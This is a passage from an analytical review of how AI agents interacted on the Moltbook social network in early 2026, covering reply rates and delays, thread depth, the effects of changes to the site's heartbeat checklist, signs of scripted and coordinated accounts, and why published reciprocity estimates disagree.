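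The test probably misclassifies many agents. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts on a random half of its visits would score about 0.7 and not be classed as autonomous. Li's data also include a 44-hour shutdown that began around the end of Holtz's period. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, 21 times before the shutdown and once when the site came back, the long gap would raise its score from 0 to about 1.5. Unless Li excluded the shutdown from the calculation, some of the most regular agents would be classed as human-prompted.

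Three and a half days are enough to show how the site worked at its launch. With 115,031 comments, chance has very little effect on a figure like 93.5 per cent. But that period is too short to show whether any two agents kept in touch. An agent that joined at the start and visited every four hours would have made only about 21 visits. Most made fewer, since Zhang and colleagues date the surge in new agents to 30 January.

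The exact moment when the data end also matters. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) identified two spam campaigns on 31 January that produced 7,179 posts, more than half as many as in Holtz's whole dataset. Only about 750 posts in that dataset had no comments, so most of the spam either got comments or was posted after the data end. If all of the spam was posted later and got no comments, including it would have cut the share of posts with a comment from 94.6 to 62 per cent.

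## The first week: whether a reply comes, and how soon

If agents answer slowly, many comments will look ignored only because the data end before their replies arrive. Eziz therefore asks separately whether each comment on Moltbook ever gets a direct reply and, if so, how long the first one takes.

### Chance and delay

One formula combines the two answers:

share of comments with a reply within time *h* = *p* × *F*(*h*)

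Here *p* is the share of comments that ever get a reply, and *F*(*h*) is the share of comments with replies whose first reply arrives within *h*. If 10 per cent of comments on a site get a reply, and 90 per cent of those get it within a minute, then 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 per cent, of all comments get a reply within a minute. The result would also be 9 per cent on a second site where half of all comments get a reply but only 18 per cent of those get it within a minute. An agent that came back much later would find replies to half of its comments on the second site, but to only a tenth on the first.

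Statisticians call a comment censored when the record ends too soon to show whether it would have got a reply. Eziz's one-hour figure leaves out the 5,844 censored comments from the last hour, out of 223,316 in total. This makes the share slightly too high, because comments from that hour count only if they got a reply. Under this rule, 9.8 per cent of comments got a reply within an hour. Counting all 5,844 as unanswered lowers that to 9.6 per cent.

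Censoring matters so little here because replies came quickly. The median delay was 4.55 seconds. About 88 per cent of first replies came within 30 seconds and 98 per cent within five minutes. Of the 21,430 comments that got a reply, only about 75 got it more than an hour later. These figures include spam.

Eziz also modelled the delays with a smooth curve, in which the chance of a first reply at age *s* is proportional to *e*^(−*βs*). This chance has a half-life of ln 2 / *β*, estimated at about 41 seconds. The curve predicts that 9.9 per cent of comments get a reply, close to the actual 9.6, but it puts the median delay at 40 seconds, nearly nine times the actual median. Replies came in a burst in the first few seconds and then almost stopped, rather than declining gradually, so Eziz treats the half-life as a secondary check.

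### A week that was mostly three days

The comments run from 28 January to 4 February 2026, but there are none for 41.7 hours between the morning of 31 January and early on 2 February. The collector probably failed to save comments during this gap, because agents were posting for much of it. The same archive has 38,166 posts from inside the gap, and its longest stretch without a post is 11.2 hours. Without those posts, the 44-hour shutdown that Li reports would explain most of the gap.

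Only 2,856 of the comments come from before the gap, and 30 of these (1.05 per cent) got a reply, after a median of almost nine minutes. The headline figures therefore describe 63.5 hours, from 2 to 4 February, and the reply rate changed within that period. Excluding the last four hours, 9.0 per cent of 199,000 comments got a reply. Subtracting these from the total gives a rate of 14.5 per cent for the last four hours, even though those comments had the least time to get a reply.

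Two larger datasets, both running to 17 February, indicate that comments did not become more likely to get a reply after late January, although the share that did rises from 6.5 per cent in Holtz's late-January data to 9.6 in Eziz's. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) covers about 10.7 million comments, of which roughly 5.7 per cent reply to another comment rather than to the post. In *Interaction Theater* (2026), which covers 3.5 million comments, the share is 5.0 per cent. Because each reply answers only one comment, the share of comments that got a reply can't be higher than these figures. In Eziz's data, replies to comments make up about 13 per cent of all comments. Either those three days were unusual or the archive caught an unusual part of them.

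The archive may also have missed slow replies. Its average thread lasted less than four minutes, whereas Li found that ordinary comments came an average of 2.4 hours after the post. Both figures could be right if the archive's collector usually fetched a thread soon after the post went up and seldom went back. In that case, the archive's estimate of *p* would be too low and its delays too short. The archive is certainly incomplete, since it has 2,856 comments up to the morning of 31 January and Holtz collected 115,031 by the end of that day. Based on the larger datasets, a complete record is unlikely to show a much larger share of comments with replies, but the 4.55-second figure is less certain.

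### Replies to replies

The average post with any comments drew 5.57 direct replies. A first-level comment, one directly under the post, drew 0.153, and a second-level comment drew 0.008. Multiplying these gives the make-up of an average thread:

- first level: 5.57 comments
- second level: 5.57 × 0.153 = 0.85
- third level: 0.85 × 0.008 = 0.007

The total is 6.43 comments, the same as the average Eziz observed. In a thousand such threads, agents would reply to comments about 850 times, and those replies would get only about seven answers. So even when a comment got a reply, the exchange nearly always ended there. That fits Eziz's finding that only about 1 per cent of pairs within threads were reciprocal.

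Eziz roughly estimates thread depth from the share of comments that get a reply within an hour. To reach depth 5, a thread needs a chain of four successive replies below a first-level comment. If the chance of a reply is 0.098 at each step, the chance of all four is 0.098⁴, or about 0.009 per cent. The actual share of threads that reached depth 5 was 0.006 per cent, or two out of 34,730.

The rule is only a heuristic, and the close match is mostly luck. It predicts that 9.8 per cent of threads reach depth 2, but more than a third did, because a typical thread has several first-level comments and any of them may draw a reply. The rule also assumes that a second-level comment is as likely to get a reply as a first-level one, when it is far less likely. The first error makes the rule underestimate how many threads go deep, the second makes it overestimate, and the two roughly cancel at depth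 5.

### The Reddit comparison

For comparison, Eziz collected 9,878 comments from six subreddits between 31 January and 4 February 2026: r/MachineLearning, r/Python, r/artificial, r/datascience, r/learnprogramming and r/programming. Excluding comments from the last four hours, 36 per cent got a reply, after a median of 39 minutes. First-level comments received an average of 0.45 replies, three times as many as on Moltbook, and 11 per cent of threads reached depth 5.

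The sample is small and narrow, with six communities, all technical, and only 1,104 threads that had any comments. Eziz also dropped 1,570 comments, about one in seven of those collected, because they lacked the ID of the post they belonged to. Censoring is a bigger problem than on Moltbook, since a tenth of Reddit's replies took more than nine hours. The true share with a reply is therefore probably above 36 per cent. Language models may also have written some of the Reddit comments. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* restricts its main Reddit comparison to 2018 to 2021 to exclude such text.

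None of this is likely to close the gap, and comparing similar communities widens it. In Moltbook's technical submolts, only 1.7 per cent of comments got a reply. Eziz also paired 813 Moltbook threads with Reddit threads that had the same broad topic, the same hour of posting and a similar number of comments in the first half hour. The Moltbook threads averaged 2.3 comments and lasted three minutes, while the Reddit threads averaged 10 comments and lasted 8.7 hours. These pairs cover only 2.3 per cent of the Moltbook threads, so they are weak evidence about the site as a whole.

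Re-entry, the share of comments made by an account that had already commented in the thread, averaged 19.5 per cent on Moltbook and 9.4 per cent on Reddit. In the matched pairs, it was 5.6 per cent on Moltbook and 9.6 per cent on Reddit. Re-entry is a poor sign of lasting contact when a thread is over in minutes. An agent that visits every four hours can't have left and come back in that time, so it must have commented more than once in a single visit, or a script must have posted the comments. In *Interaction Theater*'s data, one agent commented 1,002 times on the same post.

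### Which comments got a reply

Eziz sorted submolts into types by keywords in their names. Nearly all the replies were in one type:

| Type of submolt | Comments | Share with a reply | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social or casual | 189,765 | 10.95% | 4.5 seconds |
| Other | 16,396 | 2.26% | 90 seconds |
| Building and technical | 8,396 | 1.72% | 104 seconds |
| Philosophy | 5,831 | 1.80% | 103 seconds |
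| Spam or low-signal | 2,495 | 0.88% | 79 seconds |
| Creative | 433 | 1.62% | 29 seconds |

The social submolts had 85 per cent of the comments and 97 per cent of those that got a reply. In all other submolts combined, about 650 of 33,551 comments (1.9 per cent) got a reply. Changing the keyword lists made little difference to the contrast between social and philosophical submolts. Replies in philosophical discussions were more often late, with a tenth arriving after 48 minutes or more, but that is only about ten replies.

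Claimed accounts, whose operators had posted the tweet that proves ownership, got replies to 19.2 per cent of their comments, compared with 8.7 per cent for unclaimed accounts. The type of submolt can't explain the whole difference, because even in social submolts the average was only 11 per cent. Claimed agents may have written better comments, or been active in threads where replies came quickly. If other agents were responding to an account's standing, accounts with more followers should also have got more replies, but the pattern is uneven. Excluding the last four hours, accounts with no followers got replies to 8.4 per cent of their comments, those with one to nine followers to 14.4 per cent, and those with ten or more to 1.7 per cent. The last figure comes from only 238 comments.

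The claimed label may be unreliable. According to Moltbook's instruction file for agents, an account becomes active only once its operator has posted the tweet. Yet accounts labelled unclaimed wrote about 90 per cent of the comments. Either the site did not enforce the rule or the archive's record of which accounts had been claimed was out of date.

### Who replies in five seconds?

The narrow spread of the delays suggests scripts more strongly than the speed of the replies does. A tenth of first replies came within 3.67 seconds and half within 4.55, so two-fifths of them, around 8,600 replies, arrived in a window of less than one second. Such clustering would be unlikely among agents on different machines, using different models and waking at different times, but it would be expected from a program that watches for new comments and answers each one.

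*Form Without Function* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about comments on posts. Among about 530,000 posts with at least one comment, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds, and a tenth of the posts received one within six seconds. The paper calls this too fast for reading and writing, but a language model can read a short post and answer it in a few seconds. It is harder to explain how an agent on a four-hour schedule came to be there so soon after a post appeared.

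Second-level comments almost never got a reply. That fits a script that answers a comment once and moves on better than it fits one innocent possibility Li raises, a mechanism that wakes an agent as soon as another agent mentions it. If many agents had used such a mechanism, two of them could have kept answering each other every few seconds, and some threads would have become very deep.

The best-known heavy commenters can't account for most of the fast replies. The four accounts behind the comment flood that Li describes wrote only 136 dated comments on 2 and 3 February, and the flood came after Eziz's record ends. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines another account, eudaemon\_0, which wrote 6,224 comments over eleven days. It posted nearly half of them less than five seconds after the comment before, and once posted two comments of more than 700 characters within a thousandth of a second of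 each other. Even if all of its comments had been replies to other comments, they would equal only about a fifth of the nearly 30,000 such replies in Eziz's data.

If scripts wrote most of the fast replies, the 9.6 per cent overstates how often agents chose to answer each other. The 1.9 per cent outside the social submolts may be closer to the ordinary rate, although scripts could have been posting there too.

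### Why most comments got nothing

The simplest explanation is that agents did not come back. Scheduled visits were four hours or more apart, so a commenter that got a reply after five seconds had usually finished its visit or was about to. Eziz found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the site's total activity, but the rhythm would not show up there if agents visited at different times.

An agent can return to the site without returning to the thread. Version 1.7.0 of Moltbook's instruction file encourages agents to "reply to replies" but lists no command for finding them, so an agent has to remember which posts it commented on and fetch each one's comments again. For regular checks, the file instead suggests fetching the ten newest posts, from the whole site or from the agent's own feed. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gives an example of an agent's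 instructions in practice. The agent fetches the 25 newest posts, comments on three that interest it, and then votes and follows, with no step that takes it back to an earlier conversation.

New posts also quickly pushed old ones out of sight. Li counted nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. At that rate, 25 new posts appeared every 50 seconds, so an agent reading the 25 newest would see none more than about a minute old. Li also found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between two agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.8 per cent came through a mention. He takes this as a sign that agents met through the feed rather than by seeking each other out. The evidence is indirect, because a post with few upvotes need not be new, but it fits the instructions.

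It is hard to tell how much of the silence comes from agents' schedules and how much from the feed, because an agent that never returns and one that returns but sees only new posts leave the same record. Telling them apart would require a log of what each agent fetched. Unlike the schedules, the feed does explain why other agents that were active at the time also didn't reply to the comments. The lists they read contained posts, and they had to make a separate request to see the comments under each one.

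Rate limits are a weaker explanation. Version 1.7.0 of the file allows 50 comments an hour, more than most agents would need in one visit. An undated copy, Implexa's *cp8 moltbook*, has stricter limits of one comment every 20 seconds and 50 a day, which could force a busy agent to choose between commenting on a new post and continuing an old exchange. But eudaemon\_0 could not have posted as it did if the site had enforced the 20-second limit. Eziz's archive lists 25,597 agents and averages fewer than nine comments per agent for the whole period, so even the daily limit would have restricted only the busiest accounts.

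Some agents may have responded to comments without using the reply function. If an agent's request doesn't include the ID of the comment it is answering, its message appears directly under the post, and Eziz's method counts it as a reply to the post. *MoltGraph* (2026) looked for responses of this kind by checking whether other agents commented on the same post afterwards. In a submolt called crab-rave, they did so after 97 per cent of the comments by each of three prolific accounts, with average delays of 26 to 146 minutes. The paper concludes that comments often trigger activity even when they get no direct reply. But a popular post keeps attracting comments whatever any one agent writes, so the later comments may not have been responses to the earlier ones.

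## The heartbeat file and the replies it produced, February and March 2026

Many Moltbook agents work from a checklist that Moltbook hosts and can change at any time. Moltbook changed it more than once in February and March 2026. Until the last of these changes, no step told agents to look for replies to their own posts. Records from these weeks may therefore help show whether agents ignored one another because of their instructions or for some other reason.

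### One run of the heartbeat

An agent on OpenClaw's default settings, with the instructions Moltbook gave out in January, would go through these steps:

1. OpenClaw's timer goes off and sends the agent a standard message, which tells it to read a list of recurring tasks on the operator's machine.
2. One item on that list concerns Moltbook. If at least four hours have passed since the last check, the agent fetches a second list from Moltbook's server.
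3. The agent follows the second list. It reads the feed, may comment on a post and may write a post of its own.
4. It records the time of the check in its memory.
5. If nothing needs the operator's attention, it answers with a fixed code, which OpenClaw discards. The agent then stops until the timer goes off again.

Willison quotes the instruction behind steps 2 and 4, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how OpenClaw starts and ends a run. The standard message may discourage long exchanges. A June copy in *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Mac computers, includes the sentence "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." An agent that treats an unfinished Moltbook exchange as an old task would drop it, unless something on the list brought it up again. The wording in February may have been different.

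Even agents that followed their instructions would not have checked Moltbook exactly every four hours, because OpenClaw's timer and Moltbook's time limit don't line up. If an agent wakes at noon and records the check at 12:02, only three hours and 58 minutes have passed by 16:00, so it waits until 16:30 and its cycle is four and a half hours. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the timer's default is an hour for some agents that use Anthropic's models, which would make the cycle five hours. Operators can also choose another interval. In the scheduled jobs that later replaced heartbeats, OpenClaw makes each check wait until the agent is idle, so the timing can drift further.

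### Forty days of threads

*Form Without Function*, by a team at the University of Passau, covers 1,312,238 posts and about 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March 2026. The posts came from 120,811 agents in 5,400 submolts. With spam included, the team found that:

- 59.6 per cent of posts had no comments.
- 85.6 per cent of the threads with comments were flat, and about 0.5 per cent reached depth 3 or more. The deepest reached 47.
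- In 91.4 per cent of the threads with comments, the author of the post never commented.
- 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five posts or comments had fallen silent by the end.

Automated messages that claim units of a cryptocurrency token may account for much of the first figure. By the team's count, they made up 64.1 per cent of posts in m/general, the largest submolt. That is about 533,000 posts, or 41 per cent of the dataset. If none of them drew a comment, only 32 per cent of the other posts went without one. The count may be too high, though, because the team's before-and-after comparisons never put the cryptocurrency share of m/general above 55.2 per cent. Post length also suggests that spam contributes to the first figure, since only 16.6 per cent of posts with ten words or fewer got a comment, compared with 84.8 per cent of those with 500 words or more.

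The share of flat threads is probably somewhat too high as well. The crawler could not page through deep threads on Moltbook's API, so it missed some nested comments. The team later collected the full threads for 7,243 heavily commented posts, but these are only 1.4 per cent of the threads with comments. Some of the rest may look flat because their replies are missing. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* covers 10.7 million comments up to 17 February, four million more than the Passau team collected in a period that ended three weeks later.

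At least 40 per cent of the threads that branched had no comment from their author, since about 74,600 threads branched and authors commented in only 44,653 threads of any kind. Authors took part in 8.6 per cent of their own threads on Moltbook, compared with the team's figure of 30 to 40 per cent for Reddit.

In 39.5 per cent of threads with comments, a single agent other than the author wrote more than half of the comments. The Passau team calls this hijacking, but a thread with a single comment from another agent meets the definition, and the median thread had only two commenters. A stricter, more informative count gives 58,747 cases of an agent writing five or more comments under another agent's post, and 4,954 of an agent doing so under its own. Agents commenting this often under another's post either return to the thread or post repeatedly during one visit, usually without an answer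 from the author. This fits the low 3.3 per cent reciprocity the team found for the whole period.

### Who was still there in March?

Of 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, the Passau team found only 3,918 that were active in the last two days of the record. An agent that posted once a week would usually count as silent over such a short period. But the check-in instructions called for several visits a day, so most agents still following them had a good chance of appearing.

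The largest group of silent agents last appeared around 1 and 2 February. The team suggests that many agents had joined during a burst of growth and did not stay active. The security shutdown is another possible cause. According to Li, Moltbook reset every agent's login token before it reopened, and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents whose operators did not reconnect them would have disappeared then, regardless of the contacts they had made. Of 629 agents that Li had classed as autonomous in his first ten days of data, 474 posted nothing in the days he added later.

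This turnover is as much of an obstacle to factions as the lack of replies. If members left at the general rate, each agent would have a 7.3 per cent chance of staying, and a group of 20 that formed in the first week would have one or two left by March on average. The members of a real group might stay or leave together, so this average does not show what happened to any particular group.

The team also concluded that there were no coordinated operators, because all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent. This does not show that each agent had a different owner, since one person can open many X accounts. The median account had no followers, and 98.8 per cent still used the default picture. Li compared agents' names instead. In his first ten days, 6,823 agents (31 per cent) belonged to groups of three or more whose names differed only by a number or a common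 ending. Some of these matches will be coincidences, since many people might call an agent "Gpt".

Several figures in *Form Without Function* are inconsistent. The number of posts with comments is given as both 530,244 and 519,297, perhaps because the higher number uses the comment counts displayed on the site and the lower one uses the comments the crawler saved. The share of agents that fell silent is 92.7 per cent in the main analysis but 96.5 per cent in a summary. These could both be right if the higher figure includes agents with fewer than five actions. The vocabulary overlap between first-level comments and the posts above them is given as either 0.69 or 3.2 per cent, with no explanation for the difference.

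### Six changes to the instructions

To find out why agents behaved this way, the Passau team used the Wayback Machine, which archives dated copies of web pages. It held 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files from 30 January to 5 March: 27 of the main file that agents read when they join, 12 of the heartbeat checklist and two of a file of rules. The team compared each copy with the one before and found six changes. It then measured activity in the seven days before and after each change, except for the last, where it measured only four days after.

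| Date in 2026 | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check Moltbook every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with a comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours: three posts, 20 comments, one new submolt | Actions on an agent's first day: 32.91 to 3.96 |
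| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzles before a post becomes visible; looser advice on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with replies on the agent's own posts as the top priority | Threads in which the author commented: 13.1% to 12.7% |

The team concludes that hard limits change behaviour at once, while advice has no effect until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. On this view, agents didn't return to threads they had started because the checklist didn't include a step for returning. If so, one edit to the file could get agents to hold longer conversations.

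The comparisons rest on the assumption that activity would otherwise have stayed the same, which is unsafe because Moltbook was changing so fast. For four of the six changes, the period after the change also includes the next one. The dates are uncertain too, since a saved copy shows only that a change had happened by the time the copy was saved. The 12 copies of the checklist span five weeks, so they are about three days apart on average.

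### Why did fewer posts get comments?

The Passau team explains the fall from 90.1 to 32.0 per cent by saying that posts multiplied faster than comments, so agents could not keep up. Something besides more frequent visits must have changed the balance, because visiting more often should increase posts and comments in proportion. Suppose an agent writes one post and five comments on each visit. With six visits a day, it writes six posts and 30 comments. With 48 visits, it writes 48 posts and 240 comments, which is still five comments for every post.

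The limit on comments could have done so. If the same agent had to stop at 100 comments a day, it would write about two comments per post instead of five. The Passau team suggests that an influx of new agents hid the effect of the limit. A simpler explanation is that Moltbook did not enforce it, which seems to have been the case in early February. The four accounts in Li's comment flood wrote 118,199 comments on 5 February alone, an average of almost 30,000 each, when the instructions allowed 100.

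A more likely cause is a change in who was posting. On 11 and 12 February the site received up to 148,897 posts a day, while daily comments in the Passau data fell below 10,000. Even if every comment had gone to a different new post, at least 93 per cent of the posts on such a day would have had none. These days came at the end of the comparison period or just after it, during a surge in automated posting. Comments had peaked at 2.2 million a day less than a week earlier, so gaps in the crawl may also explain part of the drop.

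It is also unclear how many agents received the new interval. Each agent copied the rule about when to check into a list on its operator's machine when it joined. An agent that joined in January had "4+ hours" in its list and would have kept that interval unless it or its operator later replaced the line. The change on 5 February would therefore have reached new agents first. To separate the effect of the change from the effect of the newcomers, a researcher would have to compare agents that joined before the change with agents that joined after it.

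The median wait for a first comment rose from 36.2 to 51.2 seconds after the change, although *Form Without Function* describes agents as responding faster.

### The caps on new agents

The breakdown in *Form Without Function* gives reason to doubt that the caps of 8 February worked, even though first-day activity fell by 88 per cent. New agents wrote an average of 3.78 posts on their first day before the caps and 3.57 after, although the new maximum was three. Many agents must therefore have exceeded the maximum, unless the paper's "first day" is longer than the 24 hours in the rule.

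Nearly all of the fall was in comments. If the team's "actions" are posts and comments, new agents went from an average of about 29 comments on their first day to 0.39, which means most of them wrote no comments at all. The rule did not require this, since a cap of 20 only affects agents that would otherwise have written more than 20 comments.

The mix of new agents had probably changed. Their number rose from 24,478 in the week before the caps to 68,629 in the week after, which included the surge of 11 and 12 February. A script that registers an account to claim tokens writes a few posts and no comments, so many such accounts would produce these figures with or without a cap. The earlier average may also have been unusually high, because that week included the comment flood.

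The effect of the ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general is similarly hard to isolate. Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83 per cent, but their share of the submolt fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, so other posts must have fallen by about 79 per cent, from roughly 35,300 a day to 7,500. The ban may have had some effect, but most of the drop was part of a general decline in posting as the surge ended.

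### When answering replies became the first task

The redesign of about 1 March is the only direct test of whether a checklist can bring authors back to their own threads. Moltbook cut the list from eight steps to four, began it with a page that shows activity on the agent's own posts, and made answering that activity the top priority. In the four days the Passau team could observe, the share of threads with a comment from the author went from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent.

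The team suggests that the change needs more time. That is possible, but an agent that checked once an hour would have fetched the new list almost a hundred times in four days. If agents do everything on the list, many authors should have started answering within a day. Either most authors were not following Moltbook's current list or they followed it without answering. Scripts, for example, would not read the list. Agents could also be using an old copy, because the joining instructions that Willison quotes include a command to save the list on the operator's machine.

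The uncertain date of the redesign is another difficulty. The team starts its "after" period on 5 March, the date of the first saved copy. If the new list went up on 1 March, it was already in place for four days of the "before" week. The team would then be comparing agents that had mostly received the new list with agents that had all received it, which could hide a real effect. Author participation was 13.1 per cent in the "before" week, compared with 8.6 per cent over the whole record. Some of that rise could be an early effect of the new list, or the rise may have begun before the list changed.

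*Form Without Function* explains the post authors' absence in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the paper attributes it to the instructions, so rewriting the list should fix it. In another, the paper attributes it to the habits of the underlying language models, because it persisted through all six changes. The four days of data are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Posts per day fell by 48 per cent after the redesign, which the team attributes directly to a new line in the checklist, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." But posting had surged beforehand, from about 12,200 posts a day in the week before 25 February to 33,900 in the days before the comparison date in March, so some of the later fall to 17,600 would probably have happened anyway. The new line is advice that the site does not enforce, so if it did cause the fall, it is evidence against the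 team's rule that only hard limits work.

An experiment could measure the effect of the reply step by giving half of a set of agents a checklist with that step and the other half the same checklist without it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* used a similar setup. Its researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook, and each agent visited every 20 minutes, making about 400 visits in a week. The first step of the checklist was to look at notifications and reply to comments on the agent's own posts. But every agent had the same checklist, so the study cannot show what difference that step made. It does show that an operator can replace Moltbook's routine with another one, and agents with such a routine would not respond to Moltbook's edits.

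### Does the schedule show in the data?

If the heartbeat governed when agents were active, their comments might show a regular rhythm. Eziz looked for one in 220,461 comments from 2 to 4 February, before the interval changed. His method places each comment on a clock face that takes four hours to go round, and then averages the positions:

*r* = | (1/*N*) Σ *e*^(2π*i* *t*/4) |

Here *N* is the number of comments and *t* is the time of each comment in hours. The result is 0 if comments are spread evenly around the clock and 1 if they all fall at the same point. Eziz found a value of 0.0308. A site would have about the same value if 3 per cent of its comments came at one fixed moment in every four hours and the rest were evenly spread.

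This small departure from an even spread is statistically significant because there are so many comments. The test statistic, *N* × *r*², is 209, well above the significance threshold of about 3. Eziz treats the rhythm as real but too weak to matter. A separate analysis, which breaks activity down into cycles of different lengths, showed no distinct peak at four hours.

The result rules out agents all visiting together, but *r* would also be close to 0 if each agent kept to its own four-hour schedule from a random starting time. Even a single agent on the four-and-a-half-hour cycle would leave *r* close to 0, because each visit would fall half an hour later on the four-hour clock and eight visits would be spread evenly around it.

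Testing for individual schedules requires each agent's own record. The Passau team measured how much the gaps between actions varied for each of the 100 most active agents that were still active at the end. They used the same ratio as Li, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, but counted comments as well as posts. They classed a ratio of 0.7 or more as irregular, and 99 of the 100 agents were above 0.7.

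The agents could still have had a schedule. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and writes five comments, ten seconds apart, has four short gaps and one very long one in each cycle, so it scores about 2 and counts as highly irregular. Li avoided this problem by leaving comments out.

The team also compared the gaps with those expected if each account acted at random moments, at a steady rate. The two distributions differed by as much as 42 percentage points, which the team takes as evidence of bursts. But the test pools all 100 accounts. If one account acts at random about once a minute and another about once an hour, the combined gaps will not fit a single rate, even though neither account acts in bursts.

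The shortest gaps are better evidence. Of 545,833 gaps, 26.1 per cent were under one second. The busiest account posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A script sending prepared messages in batches could work at that speed, but an agent that reads each post, then writes and sends a comment before moving to the next could not. These 100 accounts produced about 7 per cent of everything in the dataset, so their habits are weak evidence about the ordinary agent, but they can distort any average that weights every comment equally.

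### The shutdown as a test, and four accounts that moved together

Li hoped the shutdown would confirm that regular timing is a sign of autonomy. The tokens had to be renewed by hand, so he expected agents under close human control to return first. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. However, his main result puts the irregular share at 54.8 per cent of all classified agents, and he does not explain why the baseline here is lower.

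Elsewhere in the same paper, Li reports the opposite order. The share of agents with regular timing jumps from 9.2 per cent around the shutdown to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February. He attributes this to scheduled agents, which needed no reconnecting, coming back before the human operators did. But the jump may be an artefact of the shutdown, because the long gap it left makes regular agents look irregular in any period that includes that gap.

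Li's times for the shutdown are also inconsistent. He gives its length as 44 hours, but his start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. His own data include comments from 2 February, and Eziz's record shows them arriving steadily from early that morning. The six hours Li examined were therefore probably not the first six after the site came back. Without this test, the timing measure has little support, because Li found it unrelated to promotional language or to the kind of X account behind the agent.

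Timing is more useful for finding accounts that act together. The four accounts behind the flood of 5 February were EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li takes this as evidence of a single operator running one script through a list of posts.

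Any estimate of the four accounts' share of all comments depends heavily on which comments Li collected. The four wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 per cent of those he collected for the first ten days. But his full set of 447,043 comments is only 11.6 per cent of the 3.86 million the site had counted by 10 February. The 131,399 comments are 3.4 per cent of that total, and the true share is higher if the four also wrote some of the comments he missed. After 5 February they almost stopped commenting, and their share of the comments he collected fell to 0.5 per cent.

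ClaudeOpenBot wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours, and FiverrClawOfficial wrote 6,705, most often three seconds apart. A further 174,282 comments, 39 per cent of Li's set, had no author name. Any count of who replied to whom has to leave these out, because nobody can assign them to a pair of agents.

In a reply network, the four flood accounts could look like a small faction, because they commented on the same posts within seconds of one another throughout the day. Their writing would not have revealed the coordination, since Li found that their comments varied more than those of ordinary agents. Their average similarity was 0.157, against 0.258 for ordinary agents, where 1 means identical in meaning. He admits that this is evidence against a single operator, unless the operator used varied prompts. The timing shows that the accounts worked through the same posts together, but not whether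 one person or several ran them.

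## Why reciprocity on Moltbook is reported as 20, 3 and 1 per cent

Published estimates of reciprocity on Moltbook, the share of ties that run both ways, differ by a factor of about twenty. Holtz reports 19.7 per cent, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) 12.9 per cent, *Form Without Function* 3.3 per cent, Eziz 1.0 per cent and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) 0.95 per cent. All five figures include spam. The studies differ in their units, their dates, what they count as a tie and how many of the site's comments they collected.

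### The figures in one unit

Eziz's figure is a share of pairs, while the other four are shares of arrows. If *r* is the share of arrows that have a partner running the other way, then:

share of pairs that are mutual = *r* / (2 − *r*)

The raw counts give the same result. Holtz reports 70,145 arrows joining 63,246 pairs. A mutual pair has two arrows and a one-way pair has one, so subtracting pairs from arrows gives 6,899 mutual pairs, or 10.9 per cent of all pairs. *Form Without Function* lists 18,855 reciprocal cases among 1,151,825 arrows. These cases must be pairs, because 18,855 arrows would be only 1.6 per cent of the total, half the published figure. About 1.7 per cent of pairs were therefore mutual.

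| Study | Dates in 2026 | What makes a tie | Share of arrows | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | Any reply, in any thread | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | To 4 February | Any reply, on English-language posts | 12.9% | 6.9% |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January to 9 March | Any reply, in any thread | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Eziz | 28 January to 4 February | A reply within one thread | 2.0% | 1.0% |
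| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | A comment directly on a post | 0.95% | 0.5% |

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 2.9 per cent for 27 January to 28 February, described as mutual commenting between pairs of agents. If this is a percentage of arrows, it is equivalent to 1.5 per cent of pairs, which is close to the figure in *Form Without Function*. If it is already a percentage of pairs, it is well above that figure.

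Using the same unit brings Eziz's figure closer to the one in *Form Without Function*, but Holtz's figure is still more than 20 times the one from Price and colleagues.

### Conversations and visits

Holtz counts two agents as a mutual pair if they comment on each other's posts. Eziz does not, because that study counts ties only within a single thread. Price and colleagues also count agents who comment on each other's posts, but they collected only comments made directly on posts, so they miss a pair in which A replies to B's comment.

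Most of Holtz's mutual ties probably came from agents commenting on each other's posts rather than conversing within a thread. Eziz's data contain nearly 30,000 replies to comments but only 1,621 mutual pairs within threads, or about one for every 18 replies. Holtz found an average of 0.07 replies per comment, or about 8,000 replies in all. At Eziz's rate, these would produce about 440 of Holtz's 6,899 mutual pairs. The rate may have been different in January, but even a rate four times as high would account for only about a quarter of the pairs.

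Two agents in Holtz's network can therefore have a mutual tie if each has commented just once on a post by the other, even if neither read the other's comment.

### What missing comments do

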